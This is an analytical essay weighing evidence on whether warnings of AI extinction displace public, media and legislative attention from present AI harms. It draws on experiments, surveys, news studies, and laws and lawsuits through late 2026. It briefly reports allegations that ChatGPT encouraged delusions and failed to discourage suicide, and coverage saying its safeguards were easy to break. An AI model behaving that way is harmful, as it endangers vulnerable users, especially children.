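Failing to find a drop in concern doesn't show that there was none. An experiment on twenty people would hardly ever find a significant drop, even if warnings of extinction did reduce concern. To support the claim that an effect is negligible, researchers can use an equivalence test. They set a margin in advance, based on the largest change they would consider too small to matter. Then they calculate the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, and call the effect negligible only if the whole range lies within the margin.

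In the third study, the rated impact of immediate risks rose by 0.11 points with a p-value of 0.45. These figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40 on the ten-point scale, though the ends could be off by a hundredth or two because the figures are rounded. An equivalence test would normally use the narrower 90% interval, about −0.13 to +0.35. The effect would count as negligible if the test's margin were half a point in either direction, but not if it were a tenth of a point.

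A drop as large as the 0.42 points in the second study is therefore well outside the range consistent with the third study, but a drop of 0.15 is not. A drop of 0.15 could mean that 15 people in every 100 lowered their rating by one point. That would be a small change, but the headlines also had little effect on views of existential risk, raising its rating by only 0.31 points on the ten-point capability scale. The same kind of reconstruction gives an interval of about −0.11 to +0.39 for immediate risks on that scale. At the lower end, people would have lost 0.11 points of concern about immediate risks for 0.31 points gained on existential risk, a displacement rate of about 0.35. The best estimate is that concern about immediate risks rose by 0.14 points, which makes the rate about −0.45, or substantial crowding in. The same people's answers to the five-point version of the question also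 point to crowding in.

Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that warnings of extinction do not cause a large loss of concern about present harms, and their data lean towards a small gain. But their article reports no equivalence test, and the claim in its title that these narratives "do not distract" is stronger than the data support. Hoes made a weaker claim in a University of Zurich press release, saying that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

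### What a short experiment leaves out

Participants read only five headlines. Someone following the news in September 2026 could have read that many in a morning and continued for weeks. Longer exposure can change people's views much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk, debate and question session at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among 89 attendees who completed a survey before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. These people had chosen to attend and were already unusually worried, and the survey covered only existential risk, so we don't know whether they became less concerned about anything else. But if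 worry about extinction does displace other worries, a study of an event like this would be more likely to detect it than a study using a few headlines.

Critics fear that stories about extinction replace stories about present harms. Testing that means comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about biased software or deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups, but the effects they give in the text of the article appear to be relative to a control group that read nothing. An article on extinction could leave someone slightly more worried about deepfakes than before, yet less worried than an article about deepfakes would have.

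Participants could also rate every harm highly, whereas a legislature with limited time has to choose which bills to take up. Hoes and Gilardi did collect some answers that come closer to a choice. Over the first two studies, they asked people to rank outcomes, rate the importance of other societal issues, say whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development, sign it, and give their views on AI policies. They measured 19 outcomes, but the article's main text gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data and code, so other researchers can use the ratings of other issues to examine whether extinction talk displaces concern about problems unrelated to AI, and the petition responses to examine whether worry turns into action.

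### When people have to choose

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker support for preventing extinction when people had to rank it against other issues. The paper covered extinction from any cause, with advanced AI as one example alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. In July 2022, 62.7% of 185 Americans surveyed agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". In March 2024, a different group of 251 Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

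Participants' rankings of extinction varied more than their rankings of any other issue, and more than they would have if spread evenly from first to eighth. Many participants must have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom, which the average doesn't show. A warning might affect these two groups quite differently.

Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities. In January 2023, they asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should come first. Half of the participants had first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people, which was meant to make them consider how much worse the death of everyone would be. This lowered the median answer from 20% to 9.5%. Everyone then rated how to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and each of five current problems, from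 −3 (strongly favouring the current problem) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction prevention). The average was 0.64 in the group that had considered the city and 0.54 in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

In a second experiment that March, with 568 Americans, some participants took a 10-to-15-minute lesson in multiplying the probability of an outcome by its value. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction ended up at 5% rather than 12%, but they divided resources almost exactly as the others did. Coleman and colleagues think people's priorities may be relatively fixed. If so, warnings could change what people believe about extinction without greatly reducing support for healthcare or schools. That counts against crowding out, but neither experiment used news of a danger from AI or included present AI harms among the alternatives.

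Answers can be unstable even when a question is about limited resources. People in the January experiment leaned towards preventing extinction, while those in the March one leaned towards current problems by about 0.7 points on nominally the same scale. Opinion is unlikely to have moved so far in two months. One possible cause is that the January participants had just read a scenario in which a disaster, if it happened, would certainly kill everyone, whereas the March participants had just estimated how likely extinction was.

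Experts' answers also depend on how the question is asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts. Specialists rated the severity of risks in their own areas, and then everyone chose three top concerns from a list of 24. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 20th by severity but eighth among the top concerns. Part of the difference may come from people choosing risks outside their expertise.

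*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans about messages on AI. Respondents saw four messages at a time, from a set of 18, and chose the most and the least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk did worst overall, although they came fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations and want policies to reduce AI's risks, including extinction. They recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children because they expect alarm about everyday harms to create demand for rules that would also reduce the catastrophic ones.

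After more than two years of prominent warnings about extinction, Americans who had to choose still found messages about jobs and children more compelling. This counts against the idea that talk of extinction had already pushed everyday harms out of people's minds. It doesn't rule out some displacement, since the messages about jobs might have done even better if nobody had heard of extinction by AI. The survey also came before the attention surge of September 2026. At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Yet Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that people were "much more worried" about others using AI to do harm.

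### Are worries about AI complements?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and considers extinction a serious danger, argued after Hoes and Gilardi published their results that explaining a new way in which AI is frightening tends to make its other dangers seem more frightening too. He read their results as showing that the headlines about extinction clearly increased concern about immediate risks. That is too strong for the third study, where none of the increases remained significant after adjustment, but it is closer to the data than the claim that the headlines reduced concern.

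Mowshowitz allows for exceptions. He says that people with a limited budget for reducing risks have to choose among them, and that in politics an opponent can answer a long list of concerns by attacking the weakest. He also complains that officials in Washington who dislike AI ethics have become hostile to the word "safety", which makes it harder to interest them in extinction risk. If he is right about that, one concern can reduce support for another even when people associate the two.

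The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, welcomed the experiments and said he had been wrong, although he had changed his mind more than a year earlier for other reasons. He distinguished distraction in individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy. He thought that events had supported neither claim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of risks from treating AI systems as human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the question open for funding, regulation and how institutions set their agendas.

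Surveys seem to support Mowshowitz, because people who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about the rest. For *Study Report*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 about 16 concerns, from low-quality AI content to superintelligence. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. All 16 concerns were positively correlated with each other. The average correlation was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers.

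But such correlations don't show whether worrying more about extinction makes people worry more or less about present harms. Suppose Ana rates her worry about both extinction and scams at 8 out of 10, and Ben rates his at 3 for both. A warning then raises each person's worry about extinction by one point and lowers their worry about scams by half a point. Ana is now at 9 and 7.5, and Ben is at 4 and 2.5. Ana still worries more than Ben about both, so the correlation is just as strong, even though the warning reduced each person's concern about scams. The correlation could arise because some people are generally more anxious, distrust technology companies, or tend to give high ratings.

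Following the same people over time is better. Sisco and colleagues did this and found that growing worry about COVID-19 went with greater worry about the climate. Even then, a bad month at work could make someone more worried about everything. An experiment avoids this problem, so the small and uncertain increases Hoes and Gilardi measured in their experiment are better evidence that the two concerns are complements than the much stronger correlations in the survey.

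Recent changes in American opinion offer another way to check. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about that outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If worry about extinction displaces worry about present harms, liberals' concern about biased software should have fallen relative to that of conservatives. Travis M. found in late 2025 that conservatives were still slightly less concerned than progressives about bias and about inequality caused by AI. One survey cannot show whether the gap had narrowed, but a pollster who asked about bias in 2023 could find out by asking again. The result would still be only suggestive, because other political events since 2023 may have changed how the two groups see AI.

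## Do news coverage and lawmaking have room for both?

Warnings of extinction could reduce news coverage of present harms, or laws against them, even if the public stays as concerned about those harms as before, because front-page space and legislative time are limited.

### Competition for limited space

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource. Each place where people take up social problems has a limited "carrying capacity". A newspaper has a limited number of columns, a congressional committee can hold only a certain number of hearings, and a foundation has a limited amount of money. Problems compete for this space and need sustained drama to keep it, so a problem can drop off the agenda while it is still getting worse. Success in one place also helps in the others. For example, a hearing makes news, and the news leads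 to another hearing.

Carrying capacity can grow. Maratea applied the theory to blogs in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* and concluded that they had more room than traditional outlets. A news website can publish as many articles about AI as its staff can write, but its staff and readers still have limited time, and the internet has not given legislatures more days in session.

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, made the stronger claim that setting the public agenda is a zero-sum game, in which one issue rises only at the expense of others. An American network newscast of the time had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* had room for about eight. Zhu proposed a model of how coverage moves public concern between issues. With only two issues, it is

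change in P = b × M × Q − c × N × P

where P is the share of people who consider the first issue the country's most important problem, M is the amount of news about it, Q is the share who name the other issue, and N is the amount of news about that one. The right-hand side uses values from the week before. The first term represents people whom the news recruits from the other issue, and the second represents people who defect to it. If issues compete, b and c should both be positive.

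Zhu tested the model on 48 weeks of news and polls from June 1990 to April 1991, using the three issues that most concerned Americans, which were the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. As predicted, news about the deficit drew people away from the war, and the reverse was also true. But news about either one increased concern about the recession. Zhu attributed this to reporters often speculating about the damage to the economy when they covered the deficit or the war.

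This is a mixed result for a zero-sum theory, especially since the polls asked people to name the most important problem. Someone who switched to naming the war usually had to stop naming the deficit, even if it still troubled them. Zhu acknowledged exceptions, citing research in which coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either independent or mutually reinforcing.

For AI, much depends on whether the relationship between extinction and deepfakes as news subjects is more like that between the war and the deficit or that between the war and the recession. A reporter who interviews a scientist about extinction may well ask about jobs and fraud too, which suggests it is more like the war and the recession. However, related subjects can also compete. Jang and Park, in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, studied four months of tweets, blogs and online news after the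 2014 Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea, and found that attention to one target of blame displaced attention to another. Extinction and biased software might compete in the same way to be seen as what is wrong with AI.

### When other news gets in the way

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the massacre at Columbine. American network news covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm, and the US government gave the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, on a quieter news day, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size. The American ambassador declared that storm a disaster two days later, which released aid.

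Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether this was a coincidence. They studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered about 10% of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance provided relief for 19%. Simply comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't would be misleading, because worse disasters attract both more coverage and more aid. So they used the amount of competing news as a natural experiment. They measured it by whether the disaster happened around the Olympic Games and by "news pressure", the number of minutes that newscasts gave to their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. On the day of the verdict in O.J. Simpson's murder trial, for example, those stories took up an average of 16.5 minutes, and NBC reported nothing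 else.

When the top three stories took up 2.4 more minutes, a large but not extraordinary difference, the chance that a disaster made the news fell by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief fell by 3. During the Olympics, these chances fell by about 5 and 6 points respectively. The Olympics don't affect how badly disaster victims need help, so Eisensee and Strömberg concluded that the loss of coverage caused the drop in relief.

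The effect of news coverage on relief varied greatly between disasters. Some are so severe that they receive aid anyway, and others are too small to receive it even if they appear on television. Averaged over all disasters, coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. For disasters that made the news only when little else was happening, the estimate was about 70 points, though the true figure could be as low as 20.

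If AI news works like this, the harms most likely to lose coverage are those that would only just have made the news. In a week full of warnings about extinction, a chatbot that encourages a teenager to commit suicide will still be reported, but a state auditor's report on faulty software for unemployment benefits might not be. A study of total coverage could then find little displacement even if a few neglected problems had lost nearly all the attention they would have received.

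But there are two reasons to expect a smaller effect on laws about AI. An ambassador could declare a disaster within days and release up to $50,000, whereas a bill takes months, which gives its subject many chances to return to the news. Extinction by AI and deepfakes are also much more closely related subjects than the Olympics and a flood. When Eisensee and Strömberg looked for "disaster fatigue", they found instead that the networks were around 7% more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent within the previous three days. This may only mean that viewers were already interested in such disasters, but it fits the idea that covering one story can make coverage of similar stories more likely.

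### How much space has extinction taken?

News about AI's dangers has covered societal and legal risks far more often than existential ones. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyzed 16,312 English-language articles that a language model had identified as describing negative effects of AI. The articles came from news outlets in 27 countries and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. Half covered societal risks, mainly economic harm and political deception, and a third covered legal risks and risks to people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%.

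These figures suggest a rough limit on direct displacement. About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk. If each had replaced an article about another harm from AI, coverage of those other harms would have been reduced by about 7%. The real loss was probably smaller, because the shares of the six categories add up to 115%, so many articles must have covered more than one kind of risk. But other subjects could have lost more than space if covering extinction took up the time of reporters who would have investigated biased software.

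The 7.2% is uncertain. The researchers compared the language model's labels with their own, and kept only the categories where the model found at least 70% of the examples they had identified. In some of these categories, more than a third of the model's labels still differed from theirs. The researchers could also download only about a quarter of the articles they tried to collect, partly because of paywalls.

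Existential risk can seem to get more coverage when articles are labelled differently. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a second study by the same researchers, used a category called "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", which appeared in 20% of American articles about AI's negative effects. In this category, left-leaning outlets reported that ChatGPT's safeguards were easy to break, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI annihilating humankind. Someone who counted the whole category as existential risk would conclude that the subject took up nearly three times as large a share of coverage as in the 27-country study.

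Comparisons between outlets show no clear trade-off. In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of articles compared with 6.8%. Among American outlets in the second study, right-leaning ones also wrote more about discrimination and toxic content, in 36% of articles compared with 25%, although they often complained that AI discriminated against conservatives. They wrote less about economic and environmental harm. Political preferences explain these differences at least as well as competition for space does.

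An average over nearly three years could also hide a sharp change in spring 2023, when the pause letter and the statement on extinction appeared. Allaham and colleagues collected their articles by date, so a monthly breakdown could show whether stories about discrimination became rarer that spring and whether they later became more common again.

### What people searched for in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues relied on search data from Grunewald, who used Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk from AI affected interest in 14 other topics: four harms or fields of concern, five prominent critics and five organisations. His model assumed that general interest in AI affects interest in both existential risk and the other topic, that interest in existential risk may affect interest in the other topic, and that nothing else affects both. If these assumptions hold, comparing periods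 with the same level of interest in AI but different levels of interest in existential risk reveals the effect.

The table gives six of his results in standard deviations, which measure how much searches for a topic normally vary. The last column compares the months after existential risk became prominent with the months between ChatGPT's release and that point.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change after spring 2023 |
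|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to +0.30 | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

An effect of 0.3 would move a topic from its median level of interest to about the 62nd percentile. The interval includes zero for ten of the 14 topics. Grunewald concluded that attention to existential risk had probably not reduced attention to present harms so far, but he called the evidence weak and acknowledged that the model probably omits confounders.

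The copyright result shows why those confounders matter. Searches for copyright grew more than searches for any other topic, yet it has the most negative estimated effect. Both could be true if searches for copyright would have grown even more without the talk of extinction. But the Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, months after that spring's warnings. A lawsuit that happens to come when interest in extinction is fading will make it look as if attention to one topic reduces attention to the other. Many searches for copyright also have nothing to do with AI, so Grunewald considered this result fairly uninformative.

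The gains are doubtful too. As a check, he applied the model to people known for warning about AI, who should obviously benefit from interest in existential risk. The estimated effect was 0.3 for the computer scientist Stuart Russell but only 0.1 for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called in *Time* magazine for AI development to be shut down. It seems unlikely that interest in extinction helped Bender, who dismisses the danger, four times as much as it helped Yudkowsky. The estimates probably reflect something else, such as which weeks each of them was in the news.

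Even if more people did search for Bender, they may have done so because she was arguing about extinction. Grunewald's finding that she, Whittaker and Narayanan gained Twitter followers unusually fast around that time may have the same explanation. Critics can become famous for saying that the public is discussing the wrong subject without getting it to discuss the issues they care about.

### The surge of September 2026

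The warnings of September 2026 came from current or recent employees of a leading laboratory. CBS News reported one on 9 September in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The next day's *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* accompanied an interview in which Coxon compared the development of AI to the film *The Terminator*. On 27 September, the network published *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, a feature for its Sunday morning programme.

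Three prominent items in under three weeks show that the subject stayed in the news for more than a day. They don't show what the network would have broadcast instead.

In his November interview with Mills, Mollick also said journalists were missing detailed accounts of what is happening inside companies. He was shocked by how rarely workers and managers appeared in coverage of AI. "It's all tech people talk," he said. That is partly a complaint about who gets quoted, and fewer stories about extinction would not necessarily fix it, because a newspaper could cover only AI's effect on jobs and still quote only the people who build the systems.

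Political attention may also respond differently to surges than to steady coverage. *The non-linear effect of information on political attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) examines media storms and congressional hearings. "Non-linear" here means that hearings do not rise in proportion to news. Twenty stories in a week might therefore affect Congress quite differently from twenty spread over a year, and evidence from a quiet period may be a poor guide to September 2026.

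### Laws and summits in 2023 and 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government about their safety tests. It also included measures on bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini, who argued that same month that hypothetical harms were taking lawmakers' attention, welcomed the order as quite comprehensive. Both agendas advanced in this case. But the White House had already published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, which covered discrimination and privacy among other subjects. The alarm about existential risk in 2023 might have helped turn the blueprint's voluntary principles into government policy, or it might have taken up space in an order that was coming anyway.

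Grunewald also pointed to bipartisan bills that members of Congress introduced between June and November 2023, on subjects such as workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. The bills show that some legislators were still interested in present harms. They provide little evidence about competition for legislative time, because introducing a bill takes far less time than passing one.

The British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is the clearest case of one agenda taking space from the other. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth combined democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses, but considered existing international processes and national policies better suited to addressing them. It is doubtful, though,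 that the summit took much attention away from present harms, because Britain called it out of concern about the most advanced AI systems and might not have held a summit otherwise. The loss would be whatever else ministers and officials would have done with the time.

Newsom signed laws on deepfakes, but in 2024 he vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risk. He cited the burden on the state's AI companies and the danger to innovation, and argued that smaller, specialised models could prove just as disruptive as the large ones the bill covered. His decisions might suggest that present harms took priority, but the Legislature had passed the catastrophic risk bill, while AB 2930, a bill on discrimination by automated decision systems, died that August without a final vote. Crowding out would produce that pattern in the Legislature, but AB 2930 also faced business opposition, and legislators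 had narrowed it to employment before it failed, which suggests a lack of support more than a lack of time.

### Laws and lawsuits in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 President Trump rescinded Biden's order, including both its reporting requirements for powerful models and its directions on bias. The new administration's stated aim was to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. That February, governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, where Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Existential risk lost the prominence it had at Bletchley, but present harms did not become more prominent as a result, because the aim of winning the economic race had displaced both.

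The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in the same month. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Someone worried about discrimination could fairly call this displacement, especially since the Bletchley organisers had promised that domestic policy would deal with such problems. But fraud and child sexual abuse are also present harms, and the institute gained a new team to work on criminal misuse. The government had moved from harms it considered politically contentious to harms that hardly anyone defends, rather than from present harms to future ones.

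That year the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that threatened both agendas. It would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, whether the laws dealt with catastrophic risk, chatbots or discrimination. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. If it had survived, the number of state laws on each agenda would have fallen for a reason unrelated to competition between them.

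California then passed laws of both kinds. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers and requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. In October he signed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express thoughts of suicide, and to remind children regularly that they are not talking to a person. New York also has both kinds of law. Its companion chatbot law took effect that November, and its governor signed the RAISE Act, which covers the risks of the most advanced models, in December. Congress had passed no law on catastrophic risk, but its Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes.

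Legislation on discrimination fared less well than legislation on chatbots and deepfakes. In August 2025 Colorado's legislators postponed their law against algorithmic discrimination from February to June 2026, after a dispute over the burden it would place on businesses and public bodies. In October Newsom vetoed a bill that would have restricted how employers use automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. But the same month, California's civil rights regulators began to enforce new rules on discrimination by automated hiring systems. A study that counted only statutes would miss those rules.

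If attention to extinction were crowding out present harms in general, laws on chatbots and deepfakes should have had trouble passing too. Their success suggests that the nature of the harm and the strength of the opposition matter more. A child's death or a faked nude photograph has an identifiable victim, whereas job applicants rejected by software may never find out that software rejected them. This doesn't rule out a smaller effect concentrated on discrimination. The disaster study would predict one there, since a subject with weak support may lose its chance when legislators are busy with something more dramatic.

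Counting laws could also mislead in the opposite direction. A dozen short statutes on deepfakes might take less legislative time than one bill on advanced models that every large AI company lobbies against. The better measure would be committee hearings, staff time and days of debate, sorted by the risk each bill addresses.

Action on harm to children continued after the surge of September 2026. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says that it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. The suits are evidence against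 the idea that talk of extinction stops other work. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the September surge, because lawyers normally spend months preparing such a case and had probably started before then.

### Can the two sides share their aims?

Well before most of these laws, Stix and Maas argued in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) that people concerned with near-term and long-term problems should cooperate on particular policies without settling their differences. Their argument uses an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same rule for different reasons. Governments with very different philosophies reached such an agreement when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

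Stix and Maas proposed four areas where people with different concerns about AI might agree on policy: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, protection of public debate against disinformation, and limits on technology that manipulates what people see and believe. For example, someone who opposes such manipulation because companies already profit from it could vote for the same bill as someone who fears that a future government could use it to fix its own values in place forever.

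Stix and Maas also thought that public quarrels would harm everyone involved. If researchers treat policymakers' attention as zero-sum, policymakers may come to see them as rival interest groups and discount what they say. Stix and Maas cited nanotechnology as a warning, because a bitter public debate in 2003 between the engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley turned into a caricature of the field. They took encouragement from the scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on standards for genetic engineering, and from those whose united opposition to missile defences helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Three selected cases can't establish that unity generally works, and the geneticists and arms controllers agreed far more about the danger than people in AI do.

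Stix and Maas acknowledged that an agreement that avoids the underlying dispute can break down suddenly when circumstances change, end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy, or shrink to a vague principle such as "responsible AI" that commits nobody to anything. The two sides can also still compete over the policies they don't share. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers could help an employee who discovers a dangerous capability, but it does little for someone refused a loan by an algorithm.

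Where shared aims exist, the displacement rate is harder to define, because the same hour of a legislator's time counts as work on both problems. In November 2026, for example, Public Citizen, a consumer group that had campaigned for years against political deepfakes, joined other nonprofits in suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

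Consumer law usually protects people from harms such as false advertising and hidden fees, but here Public Citizen, a consumer group, is using it against a threat to human survival. If the case succeeds, the precedent might help people defrauded by a chatbot as well as those who fear extinction. But Public Citizen's lawyers have limited time, and trying to halt the most advanced models leaves them less of it for cases about deepfakes.

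## Do companies use talk of extinction to avoid regulation?

Talk of extinction could hurt work on present harms even if newspapers and legislators had unlimited time, because companies could use it to distract from those harms. A company whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice has a reason to draw attention away from it, and can pay lobbyists and publicists to talk about extinction instead.

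### Gebru's charge

Timnit Gebru, who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026 for her work on the harms of AI, made the strongest current version of the accusation in two interviews that autumn. She told Democracy Now! that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing how faulty they are. She said the companies then lobby to police themselves so that nobody holds them "liable through existing laws". She called this regulatory capture, which usually means that an industry gains control of its regulators.

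The exaggeration matters because it changes what kind of problem AI appears to be. If a chatbot that encourages a suicide is seen as a defective product, a court can treat its maker like the maker of a faulty car. But if it is seen as an early version of a godlike mind, the problem seems to need new institutions, advised by the few people who know how to build such minds. In the interview *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru described these men's coded message that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if they don't.

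Her charge combines three claims: that companies promote warnings of extinction, that they do so to avoid rules on present harms, and that lawmakers respond as the companies intend. Any of these could be true without the others.

### Who promotes the warnings?

Some AI companies clearly do talk about extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on AI's risks in September 2026. That month Anthropic's leaked prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public, included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). But the prospectus is weak evidence of a publicity campaign, because investors can sue a company that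 hides a serious risk from them.

Other companies play the danger down. When Nick Clegg was at Meta, he wanted governments to concentrate on nearer-term problems. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other Big Tech firm. The investor Marc Andreessen, one of the largest donors to the campaign against AI regulation, dismissed fears of extinction in a widely read essay in 2023, so people can evidently fight regulation without talking up the risk of extinction.

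Gebru also said that companies were amplifying the warnings because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares, and that the companies were now using the warnings as an excuse not to sell. Altman had said that OpenAI would delay its sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Gebru's explanation is hard to refute, because it covers both selling and not selling. She also recalled Musk telling her in 2015 that AI, unlike climate change, could kill every human. There were few AI rules to avoid in 2015, which suggests that he, at least, had another reason for saying so.

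### What companies lobby for

OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Spending rose again in the third quarter, as the prospect of regulation grew (POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026)). These totals are weak evidence of motive, because American disclosure forms require lobbyists to list the bills they worked on but not which side they took.

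Companies' public positions on regulation are more informative. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. In 2024, OpenAI opposed a California bill on catastrophic risk from AI, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic concluded that it would probably do more good than harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

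OpenAI's opposition to the California bill fits a subtler version of Gebru's charge better than the simplest one. In the simplest version, companies offer lawmakers rules about future dangers to escape rules about present ones, so OpenAI should have welcomed the bill. In the subtler version, companies willingly talk about catastrophe but resist when someone tries to turn that talk into an obligation.

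OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill is better evidence for the charge. In April 2026 the company backed SB 3444, which would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability if their systems killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reports that the protection would apply even if AI helped someone create or use a biological or nuclear weapon. A developer would qualify only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). OpenAI's spokesperson told PPC Land that such approaches focus on "what matters most", which is reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use them.

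A company that supports this bill prefers publishing reports to paying damages, much as Gebru says. But the bill only limits damages for catastrophes. The family of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot could still sue, because a single death falls far below the bill's threshold. OpenAI is therefore seeking protection from liability for the disasters people warn about, rather than using those disasters to escape liability for present harms. Anthropic opposed the bill.

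The industry has usually opposed regulation of present harms with more ordinary arguments than the risk of extinction. In 2025, technology trade groups argued that AB 1064, a California bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, was too broad. They didn't bring up extinction, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

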